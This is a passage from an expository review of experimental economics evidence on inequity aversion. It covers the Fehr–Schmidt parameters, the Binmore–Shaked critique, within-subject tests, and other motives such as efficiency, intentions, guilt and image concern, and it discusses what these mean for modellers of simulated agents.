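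The most damaging objection concerns the choice of 0.6 as the β of the most generous 40% of people. Ultimatum offers show only that their β is above 0.5, and any value from there up to 1 would fit the offers equally well. The predictions for other games depend heavily on the value chosen. With *m* = 0.4, nobody contributes willingly unless β is at least 0.6. At exactly 0.6, a person is indifferent between contributing and keeping the money, and at 0.59 the 61% falls to zero. With five competing responders, a proposer whose β is above 5/6 would offer half despite the competition. Shaked calculated that a value of 0.84 would cut the 83% to 50%, because 40% of proposers would then offer half.

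So ultimatum data alone could not have produced either figure. According to Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged in an unpublished reply that results from the other games had influenced their choice, and defended 0.6 as plausible and 0.8 as extreme. In their published reply, *On Inequity Aversion* (2009), they granted that many distributions fit the ultimatum data and said they had never claimed to have found the only one. The 1999 paper indeed made no such claim, but they conceded the main point. Their exercise shows that a single population could produce all these results, but not that ultimatum behaviour predicts cooperation under punishment.

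Shaked also noticed that Fehr and Schmidt's claims had become stronger. In 1999 they described their test as "rather crude", but in a later survey they wrote that the model gave "quantitatively accurate predictions" across many games. The calculation had not changed in between, and "rather crude" describes it better.

#### The correlation between α and β

Ultimatum experiments that give each person one role cannot show whether people with a high α also have a high β. In an appendix, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the two were perfectly correlated, because they needed this for the punishment game. Shaked called this a manipulation of the calibration to fit one experiment.

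The charge is partly unfair. Fehr and Schmidt already required each person's α to be at least as large as their β. In their distribution, 40% of people have β = 0.6, and exactly 40% have an α of at least 0.6. The rule therefore requires these to be the same people, so the appendix adds nothing new.

But the rule describes real people poorly. If α and β were independent, the share of groups able to enforce cooperation would fall from 61% to about 24%. Published estimates of the correlation are close to zero or modestly positive, so a realistic prediction for the punishment game would lie between 24% and 61%, probably nearer the lower end.

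#### The changed distribution

In three later papers on employment contracts, Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors assumed a different population, in which 60% of people are selfish and 40% have α = 2 and β = 0.6. Binmore and Shaked accused them of changing the parameters whenever new data required it. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had used the same two types in all three papers, and that solving such games with four types would have been very tedious. Even with two types, each paper needed a mathematical appendix of 10 to 20 pages.

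They called the change a simplification. The averages shift only slightly, with α falling from 0.85 to 0.8 and β from 0.315 to 0.24, but the new population produces rather different results in the original games.

| Quantity | Four types (1999) | Two types (later papers) | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish proposer's best ultimatum offer | a third | nothing or 40%, equally good | 3.8% of offers below 20% |
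| Groups of four in which everyone has β above 0.5 | 2.56% | 2.56% | 27% of players contributed something |
| Groups of five competing responders with a selfish member | 83% | 99% | 71% of responders would accept zero |
| Groups of four able to enforce cooperation | 61% | 87% | roughly 80% of players contributed everything |

The first row is the problem. Under the new distribution, 60% of responders accept any offer and the rest reject offers below 40%, so a selfish proposer expects 0.6 whether they offer almost nothing or 40%. Up to 60% of proposers might then offer almost nothing, which real proposers hardly ever do. The two-type population may be adequate for studying contracts, but it no longer fits the ultimatum data from which the original distribution came. The two distributions are therefore not interchangeable for a modeller who wants one population for every game.

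#### Selective comparisons

Fehr and Gächter ran their punishment experiment both with fixed groups and with groups that changed every round. Cooperation was higher in the fixed groups, and Fehr and Schmidt compared their 61% with the results from those groups. They replied that the choice of groups does not matter, because the theory allows any common level of contributions when a group includes people willing to punish. But if contributions of 0%, 50% and 100% are all compatible with the theory, the observed 80% is not strong evidence for it. In the same reply, they criticised Binmore and Shaked's preferred explanation, which relies on social norms, for being consistent with any outcome.

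Shaked made a similar complaint about the contract papers, arguing that Fehr and Schmidt checked only which contract people chose and not the predictions that led up to that choice. One of these papers compared trust contracts, in which the employer pays a generous wage in advance and hopes for effort, with bonus contracts, in which the employer may pay a voluntary bonus after seeing the effort. The theory predicts that bonus contracts do better whatever the mix of selfish and fair people, and they did.

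In their reply, Fehr and Schmidt listed the predictions for every stage of the bonus contract:

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Average wage | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Average effort | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Average bonus | 6.2 | 10.4 |
| Employers choosing the bonus contract | 100% | 87.8% |

Average wages and effort matched the predictions very well, but employers paid bonuses about two thirds larger than predicted. Fehr and Schmidt also reported that many employers paid something between no bonus and the bonus that would have equalised payoffs, and that some were inconsistent from one round to the next. The linear formula doesn't allow for these intermediate bonuses. The averages were therefore roughly right even though many individuals behaved in ways the theory rules out.

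#### Charges that failed, and the end of the exchange

Some of Shaked's criticisms were wrong. The pamphlet argued that Fehr and Schmidt had misapplied their own result to groups of five with *m* = 0.5, which supplied about 22% of the public goods data. In these groups, one free rider is exactly at the limit where cooperation breaks down, and Fehr and Schmidt's proof covers this case. Suppose four people with α = 1 and β = 0.6 contribute 10 units each and the fifth contributes nothing. Each contributor has a utility of 17.5 and could raise it to 20.5 by stopping, so cooperation breaks down. Fehr and Schmidt blamed the misunderstanding on a misprinted inequality sign, and Shaked dropped the charge.

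Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, defended the theory on different grounds, arguing that it matters little where the parameters came from if they hold up in new data. They compared the 1999 averages with four later sets of estimates. The estimates of α ranged from 0.31 to 1.89, and those of β from −0.27 to 0.80. They concluded that most did not differ significantly from Fehr and Schmidt's values, but this is weak support because the estimates are so imprecise. They also conceded that experiments designed as strict tests fail to support this model or its rivals.

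Their general argument is right, though, and it points to better evidence than the 1999 paper contains. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr kept the original four-type distribution for their new experiments in Zurich. Once the model allowed for random errors, it correctly predicted the direction of every effect of competition, though according to Eckel and Gintis the exact figures were less accurate with competing responders than in the other games. Shaked objected that Fischbacher and colleagues gave no reason for choosing that distribution, but this hardly matters for a test of this kind, since nobody could have adjusted the distribution to fit results that did not yet exist.

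In a short rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked wrote that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims. This goes too far, because Fehr and Schmidt had disputed the claim that they changed parameters to suit each data set. Binmore and Shaked also denied having withdrawn earlier criticisms and said that the journal article contained only a selection from a longer list. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence that individual people behave consistently with one α and one β.

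### The same people in four games

In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt themselves suggested having the same subjects play several games to test whether each person's parameters, estimated from one game, predict what that person does in the others. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, did this with 72 non-economics students at Royal Holloway, University of London.

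Each student played four two-person games once, learning nothing about other people's choices until the end. The experimenters then picked one game at random and paid everyone according to their decisions in it. Eleven students' choices did not give a single value for each parameter, which left 61 students for analysis.

The ultimatum game, over £20, supplied α. Students stated whether they would accept each possible offer, and the smallest acceptable one gave their threshold. For β, Blanco and colleagues replaced the ordinary dictator game with a list of 21 choices. One option was always £20 for the student and nothing for the other person. The alternative was an equal split that rose from £0 each to £20 each. A student who is indifferent between the unequal option and £*x* each has

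β = 1 − *x*/20.

Someone who first prefers the equal split at £11 each is indifferent somewhere between £10 and £11, so their β is about 0.475. Beliefs about other players don't affect these choices, and the list gives a nearly exact value of β.

The other two games provided the test. In the public goods game, each student had £10 and *m* was 0.7, so anyone with β below 0.3 should contribute nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player moved first. Each player got £14 if both cooperated and £10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got £17 and the other player got £7. A second mover with β above 0.3 should cooperate if the first mover did. Students made decisions in both roles.

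#### The population looks right

The distribution of α was close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. The four groups they had put at 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% contained 31%, 33%, 23% and 13% of the students. For β, 56% of students were above 0.5, a statistically significant difference from the 40% Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. When Blanco and colleagues fitted one pair of values to everybody's decisions in all four games, they got α = 0.91 and β = 0.38, close to Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 averages of 0.85 and 0.315.

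But the two parameters were unrelated across people, with a correlation of −0.03, and 23 of the 61 students had a β larger than their α, which Fehr and Schmidt's rule excludes.

#### The individuals do not

For each decision, the table compares the number of students predicted to make it, based on their α or β, with the number who did. The last two columns show whether they were the same students.

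| Decision | Should have | Did | Among those who should have | Among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate when moving first | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect after the other has cooperated | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

In the first three rows, the totals do not differ significantly. Yet a student's α or β hardly helps to predict what that student did. The model predicts that students with β below 0.3 never contribute, but 13 of the 20 did. First movers cooperated equally often whether their α was high or low.

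The last row shows the opposite pattern. Almost twice as many students defected as the formula predicts, but those with a low β were clearly more likely to do so (80% against 54%). This is also the only decision in the table for which the prediction doesn't depend on what a student expects the other player to do, because the second mover already knows what the first mover chose.

The model's success with the totals is also less impressive than it looks, because it depends on assumptions about what students expected. In the model, students with β above 0.3 contribute to the public good only if they expect the other person to contribute. The prediction of 20 non-contributors came close to the actual 17 only because Blanco and colleagues assumed that the other 41 students all had this expectation. If the students had known the true distribution of α and β, the model predicts that none would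 have contributed, but 44 did. The prediction for first movers likewise assumes that they expected 67% of second movers to return cooperation, the share with a high enough β. Only 38% did, and if first movers had known that, even a selfish one should have defected.

The failure to predict individuals' behaviour should also be interpreted with some caution. With 61 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a weak link between β and, say, ultimatum offers, where the difference went in the predicted direction. Each student also made some of these decisions only once, and a single choice is a noisy measure of preferences. The results still rule out, fairly confidently, the strong link that a theory with one fixed α and β per person would lead one to expect.

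### What people carried from game to game

The students' choices were not random, since those who returned cooperation as second movers also made higher ultimatum offers (correlation 0.49), contributed more to the public good (0.41) and cooperated more often as first movers (0.43). Nine students took the cooperative option in all four decisions and eleven never did, so about a third of the sample was consistent.

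Inequity aversion does not easily explain how the nine cooperators behaved. A high α should make a person both refuse low offers and hesitate to cooperate first, but these students cooperated first and, if anything, demanded more in the ultimatum game than other students did. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the students were following a norm of cooperating and expecting others to do the same.

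Beliefs probably explain another part of the pattern. People tend to expect others to behave as they do, so someone who would return cooperation also expects to receive it and is more willing to go first. Blanco, Engelmann, Koch and Normann measured beliefs in a follow-up experiment and attributed the link between first and second moves mainly to this effect. An agent needs expectations about others as well as an α and a β, and those expectations should be correlated with α and β if the agent is meant to resemble a person.

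Fehr and Schmidt wrote in 1999 that α and β might represent a wish to reward kind behaviour and punish hostile behaviour, as well as a dislike of inequality. A dictator has no earlier behaviour to reward or punish, which could be why β from the dictator task predicted contributions and offers so poorly, while decisions as second mover predicted both fairly well. This explanation works less well for α, which predicted neither contributions nor first moves even though it came from the ultimatum game, where players have plenty of opportunity to punish unfairness.

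Other studies that compare games or roles are consistent with this. Goeree and Holt fitted the formula to seven bargaining games and estimated β at 0.66 for proposers but only 0.12 for responders. Garrod had the same people play the ultimatum game, the dictator game and two variants, and found that neither inequality aversion nor self-interest described most of them well. By contrast, Andreoni and Miller's subjects were largely consistent across dictator games that differed only in the price of giving, and Fehr, Epper and Senn report that people's types are very stable over time. People seem to keep their preferences when they repeat a task, but change them or bring in other motives when the task changes.

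Hedegaard, Kerschbamer, Müller and Tyran (2021) reach a more optimistic conclusion, which they state in their title, *Distributional preferences explain individual behavior across games and time*. This does not necessarily contradict Blanco and colleagues, who also found that β predicted one decision in another game, because preferences can help to explain a person's behaviour and still leave most of it unexplained.

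How much this harms a simulation depends on the simulation's purpose. Drawing each agent's α and β from a distribution like the 1999 one can give reasonable totals for offers and refusals, but it will often make the wrong agents generous. That matters when agents choose their partners, remember each other or meet in small groups where one person can decide the outcome. A modeller who needs realistic individuals should first check the estimated parameters against the same people's choices in a second game.

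## Separating dislike of inequality from other motives

α and β probably carry over poorly from one game to another partly because they also pick up other motives, such as a responder's anger at the proposer. The standard games cannot separate anger from a dislike of being behind, because the player who behaves unfairly in them also ends up richer. Charness and Rabin raised this objection in 2002. Giving is just as ambiguous, because a dictator who hands over half the money reduces inequality but also helps the poorer person, meets the recipient's hopes and looks generous.

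Each of these motives adds a different term to the utility function, so agents built on different motives will behave differently in situations nobody has tested. To tell the motives apart, experimenters need choices in which people with different motives would pick different options.

### The group's total and the worst-off person

Charness and Rabin ran 29 short games with 467 participants, mostly students, in Barcelona and Berkeley. In the simplest games, one person chose between two pairs of payoffs and the other person had no say. The table lists the chooser's payoff first. The last column gives the parameter values at which someone with a Fehr–Schmidt utility function would pick the alternative.

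| Option | Alternative | Chose the alternative | Fehr–Schmidt condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) | (400, 750) | 69% | α at most 0 |
| (400, 400) | (375, 750) | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley | α at most −0.07 |
| (700, 200) | (600, 600) | 73% | β at least 0.2 |
| (800, 0) | (400, 400) | 22% | β at least 0.5 |
| (200, 800) | (0, 0) | 0% | α at least 0.33 |

The choices that depend on β fit the function fairly well, but those that depend on α do not. The 1999 calibration gives 70% of people a β above 0.2 and 40% a β above 0.5. It also gives 70% an α of at least 0.5, so 70% should have turned down (400, 750) and 70% should have destroyed the (200, 800) split. Only 31% turned down (400, 750), and none of the 36 people who faced (200, 800) destroyed it.

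About half of the students gave up 25 so that someone who had the same amount as them could have 350 more. A person does this only if they put a positive weight on a richer person's payoff. Charness and Rabin's formula includes such a weight through its term for the group's total. Fehr and Charness point out that the 69% result alone is much weaker evidence, since that choice cost nothing and a selfish person could also have made it.

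Some of those who insisted on equality may not have cared about it either. In a related experiment by Charness and Grosskopf, about 33% preferred (600, 600) to (600, 900), but 11% preferred (600, 400) to (600, 600), so roughly a third of the apparent equalisers seem to have wanted to be ahead. When equality cost the chooser 25, only 12% still chose it.

*Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) extended the test to three people. If person 2 chooses payoffs of (8, 8, 8) over (9, 8, 4), the reason may be a dislike of inequality, a wish to raise the total from 21 to 24, or a wish to help the person with 4. If (11, 10, 9) is also available, it has the highest total, the highest minimum and the highest payoff for person 2, so of these motives only a dislike of inequality can still explain a choice of (8, 8, 8).

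In the experiment, economics students in Berlin chose among three options, most of which left their own payoff unchanged. The table shows three of the games, with 30 students in each. Payoffs are in German marks, and the percentages leave out students who chose an option in between.

| Chooser's payoff | Others get, largest total | Others get, smallest total | Chose largest total | Chose smallest total | Fehr–Schmidt prediction |
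|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (middle) | 16 and 5 | 10 and 1 | 70% | 3% | smallest total |
| 12 (richest) | 11 and 2 | 5 and 4 | 27% | 53% | largest total |
| 4 (poorest) | 14 and 5 | 8 and 7 | 60% | 33% | smallest total |

In the first game, the allocation with the smallest total leaves both other people worse off. The Fehr–Schmidt function still favours it, because the chooser's shortfall relative to the richer person shrinks from 8 to 2, while their lead over the poorer person grows only from 3 to 7. One of the 30 students chose it. Engelmann and Strobel also ran a version in which choosing the largest total left the student with 7 instead of 9, and 77% still chose it.

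When the chooser was the richest, most students chose to give the poorest person 4 instead of 2, although this increased the chooser's average lead. When the chooser was the poorest, no option could raise the lowest payoff, and most chose the option with the largest total payoff.

A statistical analysis of all the choices supported the same conclusion. Once the model included the group's total and the lowest payoff, the Fehr–Schmidt terms for being behind and being ahead did not significantly improve the fit. When Engelmann and Strobel left out the lowest payoff, inequality appeared highly significant. In these games, concern for the poorest person can easily be mistaken for a dislike of inequality.

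#### The reply about economics students

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, suspected that the result was largely due to what the students studied, since economics students learn early that a larger total is desirable. They repeated the game in which the chooser is the poorest, along with a similar one. Among economics and business students in Munich and Zurich, 54–58% chose the largest total and 28–31% chose the most equal payoffs. Among students of other subjects and a group of bank employees, 22–33% chose the largest total and 52–56% chose the most equal payoffs. Political views made no difference, but women chose the most equal payoffs about 10 percentage points more often than men.

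Fehr and colleagues also found a flaw in Engelmann and Strobel's statistical analysis. In these games, an exact equation links the total payoff, the chooser's own payoff and the two inequality terms, so the analyst has to drop one of them. Engelmann and Strobel dropped the chooser's own payoff. If one drops the term for being ahead instead, the total payoff no longer matters.

The reply shows that economics students are a poor guide to other people, but it doesn't show that half of the others dislike inequality. When the chooser is the poorest, the most equal option also has the smallest total, so it appeals to anyone who wants the other two to have less. But spiteful people made up only 8% to 14% of the public samples that took the Equality Equivalence Test, so spite probably explains only a minority of these choices.

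A choice among fixed payoffs can also depend on what happened just before it. When economics students played an ultimatum game beforehand, they chose the largest total payoff less often, by 25 percentage points in one game and 15 in the other. Fehr and colleagues suggest that bargaining led the students to see each other as opponents.

### Intentions

In all these formulas, only the final payoffs matter. To test whether intentions also matter, an experimenter can keep the payoffs the same and change how they came about. Blount did this in 1995 by telling some responders that a chance device had made the ultimatum offer. Responders accepted smaller amounts from chance than from a person who stood to gain.

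Changing what else the proposer could have offered has a similar effect. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which a proposer could offer either 2 out of 10 or an equal split. Responders refused the 2 in 44% of cases, but in only 18% when the proposer had no other option. With a Fehr–Schmidt utility function, anyone whose α is above 1/3 refuses in both cases. That would be 70% of people in the 1999 calibration. The 18% is a better guide to how many refuse because of inequality alone.

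Offerman (2002) measured responses to both help and harm. Players could give up one unit to raise or lower the other player's payoff by four. After a harmful choice, 83% retaliated if the other player had made it, compared with 17% if it had been made by chance. After a helpful choice, 75% rewarded the other player if that player had made it, compared with 50% if it had been made by chance. With only 12 observations per case, the difference for help was not statistically significant. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) used the same method in a game where the first player could give or take, and also found that both reward and punishment were weaker when dice had made the choice.

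Rabin's 1993 model represents such responses by adding a product to a person's payoff:

*U* = own payoff + *r* × (kindness received) × (kindness returned),

where *r* measures how much the person cares about reciprocity. Kindness is the difference between what one player gives another and the average of the most and the least they could have given. (Rabin rescales these numbers, but the simpler version works in the same way.)

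Suppose a responder receives 2 when the proposer could have offered 5. The average of these offers is 3.5, so the kindness received is −1.5. Accepting gives the proposer 8 and refusing gives 0, so accepting counts as a kindness of 4 and refusing as −4. Accepting therefore scores 2 − 6*r* and refusing scores 6*r*, so the responder refuses if *r* is above 1/6. If 2 was the only possible offer, the kindness received is zero and the responder accepts for any *r*.

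One drawback of this approach is that it often allows several equilibria, some of them odd. In one, a proposer offers 2 knowing that the responder will refuse, because each sees the other as hostile. The approach also depends on beliefs about other people's intentions, which experimenters rarely measure.

A simpler option is Charness and Rabin's reciprocity term. They estimate the weight on the other person's payoff at 0.42 for someone who is ahead and 0.02 for someone who is behind, and about 0.11 lower in both cases if the other person has misbehaved. Bruhin and colleagues use separate parameters for kind and unkind treatment, so that gratitude and anger can differ in strength.

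With Charness and Rabin's values, a person who is behind and has been treated badly puts a weight of −0.09 on the other's payoff, which corresponds to an α of 0.09. Someone with this α refuses only offers below about 7% of the sum, which is far too forgiving to match ordinary ultimatum games. Their own participants were unusually forgiving, with only 6 of 58 destroying a (200, 800) split after the other player had passed up an equal one. Charness and Rabin suspect that the way they presented the game hid its take-it-or-leave-it character.

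Unkindness had a much larger effect on the willingness to help. In Barcelona, 48% of choosers gave up 25 to raise the other player's payoff from 400 to 750, but only 7% did so if that player had just turned down (550, 550) for a chance at 750. In Berkeley, the share fell from 50% to 18%. Kind moves by the other player did not increase the willingness to help.

Inequality aversion and anger predict different patterns of choice across two of the three-person games. Person A could accept 800 for each player or let person C decide, in which case C received 400 whichever option C chose. In the first game, C could give A 100 and B 1,200, or A 1,200 and B 200. In the second, C could give A 200 and B 1,200, or A 1,200 and B 100. Someone with a Fehr–Schmidt function would choose the option that gives the poorer of the other two players 200, which favours A in the first game and B in the second. But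 80% of C players in the first game and 86% in the second gave A the low payoff. They may have been punishing a greedy act or judging A to be a selfish person who deserved less. Fehr and Schmidt treat the second possibility, which they call type-based reciprocity, as a separate motive, and these games cannot distinguish the two.

#### How much inequality aversion remains

Some behaviour that looks like gratitude may be a dislike of being ahead. Charness ran a gift exchange game in which either an employer or a chance device set wages. Workers responded to high wages with about the same effort in both cases, which dislike of being ahead can explain. They responded to low wages with less effort when the employer had chosen them, so that response also involves resentment.

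Ultimatum refusals partly reflect anger, so an agent given a high α estimated from them will also punish people who are richer through no fault of their own.

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2011) estimated the effects of inequality aversion and intentions in a representative Dutch sample, using ultimatum offers made either by a person or by chance. They concluded that inequality aversion mattered more in the population as a whole. The laboratory evidence for strong effects of intentions comes largely from students, who are less averse to inequality than the general public.

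### Guilt about other people's expectations

People may also share because they don't want to let someone down. Guilt aversion represents this with a penalty:

*U* = own payoff − γ × max(what the other person expected − what they got, 0).

Here γ measures sensitivity to guilt, and the expectation is what the decider believes the other person expects. If a customer leaves a tip of 6 but thinks the waiter expects 10, the penalty is 4γ. Guilt aversion can explain giving and cooperation, but not why anyone would pay to hurt another person.

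Guilt aversion could explain the effect of promises. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) let trustees send messages before the trustor decided whether to trust them. When the trustee made a promise, 79% of trustors trusted and 79% of trustees shared, compared with 37% and 33% when there was no promise. Trustees who shared also gave higher estimates of how much sharing the trustor had expected. This doesn't show that the expectation caused the sharing, because a person who has already decided to share may assume that others expect it. An experiment by Vanberg suggests that people also feel bound by the promise itself.

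Ederer and Stremnitzer (2017) varied trustors' expectations through a chance event that made it more or less likely that the trustee would be able to share. Both players learned the result, so trustees knew whether trustors expected more or less. Higher expectations increased sharing only among trustees who had made a promise. In a dictator game where recipients could ask for an amount, Andreoni and Rao found that larger requests brought larger gifts up to half the money, but people who asked for more than half received considerably less. Expectations seem to matter mainly when the other person has a reasonable claim.

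Stringhi (2026) compared guilt with inequality aversion in a trust game where the two lead to opposite predictions. The trustor chose whether to continue or stop, and the trustee chose whether to share or take. The table gives the trustor's payoff first, in euros.

| Outcome | Control | Trustor's starting money doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor stops | (4, 4) | (8, 4) |
| Trustor continues, trustee shares | (8, 8) | (16, 8) |
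| Trustor continues, trustee takes | (0, 11) | (0, 11) |

The trustee gives up €3 by sharing in both versions. Suppose the trustor expects a 50% chance of sharing. Taking then disappoints the trustor by €4 in the control and €8 in the other version. A guilt-averse trustee therefore shares if γ is at least 0.75 in the control, but only 0.375 in the other version, so guilt predicts more sharing when the trustor starts with more. Concern for the group's total predicts the same, because the trustee's €3 brings the trustor €16 instead of €8. Gratitude does too, because the trustor gives up a certain €8 instead of €4 by continuing.

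In the control, sharing leaves both players equal, so a trustee with a Fehr–Schmidt utility function shares if 8 ≥ 11 − 11β, which requires β to be at least 0.27. In the other version, sharing leaves the trustee €8 behind, so β must be at least (3 + 8α)/11. That minimum is 0.64 when α = 0.5 and 1 when α = 1. Only inequality aversion predicts less sharing in this version than in the control.

Sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%. Guilt aversion does not appear to explain the drop. Trustees believed that trustors expected less sharing, 20% instead of 35%, but the average disappointment from taking was, if anything, larger with the higher starting money, since 20% of €16 is €3.20 and 35% of €8 is €2.80.

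This result is good evidence for the α term, because no plausible amount of guilt or altruism would produce it, and the trustor had done nothing to provoke the trustee. However, the experiment had only 128 student participants, 64 of them trustees. Stringhi classified about one trustee in seven as inequity-averse, and only one trustee fitted the pattern for guilt aversion. Many of the others always took the money, so the change in the average does not describe what most trustees did.

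### Appearances and the available options

The wish to look fair, to others or to oneself, adds yet another term. In a simplified version of a model by Bénabou and Tirole, a person's score is

*U* = own payoff + *v* × gift + μ × (how generous the gift makes the person look),

where *v* is how much the person values giving for its own sake and μ is how much they care about the impression it makes. When other people are watching, μ can be large. In a public goods experiment by Rege and Telle, average contributions rose from 34% of the endowment to 68% when players had to count out their contributions in front of the group.

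A person who cares only about payoffs should give the same amount whether or not anyone can tell why the recipient got it. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) tested this with $20 dictator games in which, with a known probability, a random draw replaced the dictator's choice with a fixed gift. Everyone saw the outcome but not whether the dictator had chosen it. The dictator's choice takes effect only when it is not replaced, so the possibility of replacement should not affect someone who cares only about payoffs. When there was no such possibility, between 57% and 69% of dictators gave half. With a 50% chance of a forced gift of zero, 72% gave nothing and 28% gave half. When the forced gift was $1, roughly 45% gave exactly $1, which is hard to explain unless they wanted their choice to look like the result of the draw.

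#### Taking and leaving

Adding an option can also test whether a preference is fixed. A dictator with fixed preferences who would rather give $2 than nothing might take money from the recipient if allowed to, but should not switch to giving nothing. Yet when List and Bardsley let dictators take as well as give, far fewer people gave anything. One explanation is that giving nothing looks decent rather than mean when taking is possible, because it is no longer the least generous choice.

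Some people will pay to avoid deciding how to split money. Dana, Cain and Dawes let dictators leave a $10 game with $9, in which case the recipient got nothing and never heard about the game. About a third left. A selfish dictator would have done better to keep all $10, and one who disliked being ahead would have done better to keep $9 and give $1. Very few left when the recipient would not have learned about the game either way. The dictators who left seem to have wanted to avoid disappointing the recipient or looking selfish, and the Fehr–Schmidt function has no term for either.

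#### Not wanting to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave dictators a choice between payoffs of (6, 1) and (5, 5), and 74% chose the equal split. In another version, the dictators knew their own payoffs but not the other person's. In half of the cases the other person's payoffs were the same as before, and in the other half they were swapped, so taking 6 was better for both. The dictators could click a button to find out which for free.

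A person with a β above 0.2 prefers (5, 5) to (6, 1), and should therefore click. With β = 0.4, clicking gives an expected score of 5.3, compared with 4.8 for taking 6 without looking. But only half of the dictators in the original case clicked, and all of those who didn't took the 6. Only 37.5% of dictators in this case chose the equal split.

This was long the standard evidence that people give to protect their self-image, but later work has weakened it. A meta-analysis of roughly 6,500 participants by Vu and colleagues (2023) found that generous choices fell from 57% to 41.4%, less than half the drop in the original experiment. In Grossman's 2014 experiment, about 45% of participants stayed ignorant of how their choice affected the other person when they had to click to find out, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. Exley and Kessler (2023)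 had people make the same choice on behalf of two strangers, so that they could not look greedy, and most of the avoidance remained. Much of it came from inattention, confusion, or reluctance to choose between two people, so it is weak evidence of how much people value a fair self-image.

#### Can a simulated agent have a fixed β?

These experiments show that the gift in a single dictator game does not measure β directly, because it also depends on who is watching, whether the dictator could have taken money and whether the dictator could have avoided the decision. A modeller who sets β from an ordinary dictator game would make agents too generous when they can take money or avoid the decision, and probably not generous enough in front of an audience.

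However, α and β estimated from many choices are more robust. Carpenter and Robbett (2022) had participants play 45 two-option dictator games in which the price of helping or hurting the other person varied widely. Letting participants avoid information about the other person did not significantly change the estimated parameters. Concern for social image should also have little effect in the anonymous experiments that supply most published estimates, because nobody can identify the giver.

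A fixed β estimated from such choices is therefore a reasonable approximation for agents that act anonymously and know all the payoffs. If the agents can see each other's choices, the modeller needs a separate term for concern about appearances. If they can take money or leave, the modeller needs data from people who had the same options.

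## Deciding what counts as an equal share and who is compared

A modeller who has chosen a formula and estimated α and β must still decide which payoffs to count, whom to compare, over what period to add the payoffs up, and what reference point to use, meaning the payoff a person treats as fair. In laboratory experiments, the design settles all four. The instructions list the payoffs, the comparison group is whoever plays the game, and the period is the few minutes the game lasts. Participants are strangers in random roles, so equality is the natural reference point.

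Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged in 1999 that whom people compare themselves with and which outcome they use as the reference are ultimately empirical questions, and that social context and closeness probably affect the answers.

Changing the period over which people compare payoffs can reverse a prediction. Suppose two people take turns, so that one gets 10 on Monday and the other gets 10 on Tuesday, and both have α = 0.5 and β = 0.6. If they score each day separately, each has a utility of 10 − 6 = 4 on the good day and −5 on the bad one, a total of −1, so they would rather both get nothing. If they score the two days together, each has 10 and there is no inequality, so each has a utility of 10 and they prefer taking turns. The same problem arises when simulated agents collect rewards at different times.

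### Money that somebody earned

In the double-blind dictator game run by Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, about 40% of dictators still gave something away. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) kept the anonymity but had dictators earn the money first, and 95% of them gave nothing, as self-interest predicts.

*Yours, Mine, and Ours* (Oxoby and Spraggon, 2004) tested whether people are generous only with unearned money by having either dictators or recipients earn it. In each of 168 pairs, the dictator, the recipient or neither took a 20-question exam. The score determined whether the pair had $10, $20 or $40 to divide, and when neither took the exam, the experimenters provided the same amounts. Dictators who had earned the money all gave nothing. When recipients had earned it, 42% of offers were above half, and the most common offer out of $40 was 75%. When neither had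 earned it, no dictator offered more than half.

The Fehr–Schmidt function never predicts an offer above half, so it cannot explain these gifts. The dictators seem to have thought the money belonged, at least partly, to whoever had earned it. They were no more generous to recipients who had earned only $10, which took almost no effort, than to recipients who had earned nothing.

When both people contribute, the modeller has to decide which contributions count. In *Fair Shares*, Konow (2000) had pairs of students in California prepare letters for mailing and put each pair's earnings into a joint account. In some pairs, both students got 50 cents a letter but finished different numbers of letters. In others, both finished ten letters, but the experimenter arbitrarily gave them different rates, between 25 and 75 cents. A third student, paid a fixed fee, then divided the money.

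When only the rates differed, 21 of 24 of these outsiders split the money exactly equally. When the number of letters differed, they divided the money roughly in proportion to the work. Konow calls this the accountability principle, under which a person's fair share depends on what they can influence, such as effort, and not on what they can't, such as an arbitrary rate.

Students who divided the money between themselves and their partner were less principled, taking 59% on average when both had done equal work at unequal rates. Konow then asked these dictators, who all had the higher rate, to divide the earnings of two strangers, one of whom had the same high rate. Those who had taken an unfair share for themselves, 73% on average, now gave 59% to the stranger with the high rate. Konow interprets the 9 points above an equal split as self-deception, since the dictators no longer had anything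 to gain. One of them wrote, "I was getting more money for a reason." But some may have wanted to look consistent to the experimenter, who could identify them.

### Three views of a fair share

Konow tested a single principle, but people may disagree about what is fair. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), measured how many people hold each of three views. They gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each (about $50) and randomly assigned each student a rate of return that either doubled or quadrupled the money they invested.

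Each student played two games with different partners and chose to invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each, up to 300 in total. They kept whatever they did not invest, and luck determined the rate of return on the rest. Both partners then saw what each had invested and earned, and each proposed a division of their joint income. A random draw decided which proposal from the two games would count.

Cappelen and colleagues considered three fairness ideals:

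- Strict egalitarians think each person should get half of the total.
- Liberal egalitarians think each person's share of the total should match their share of the investment. This rewards choices but not luck, as Konow's principle does.
- Libertarians think each person should get what their own investment produced.

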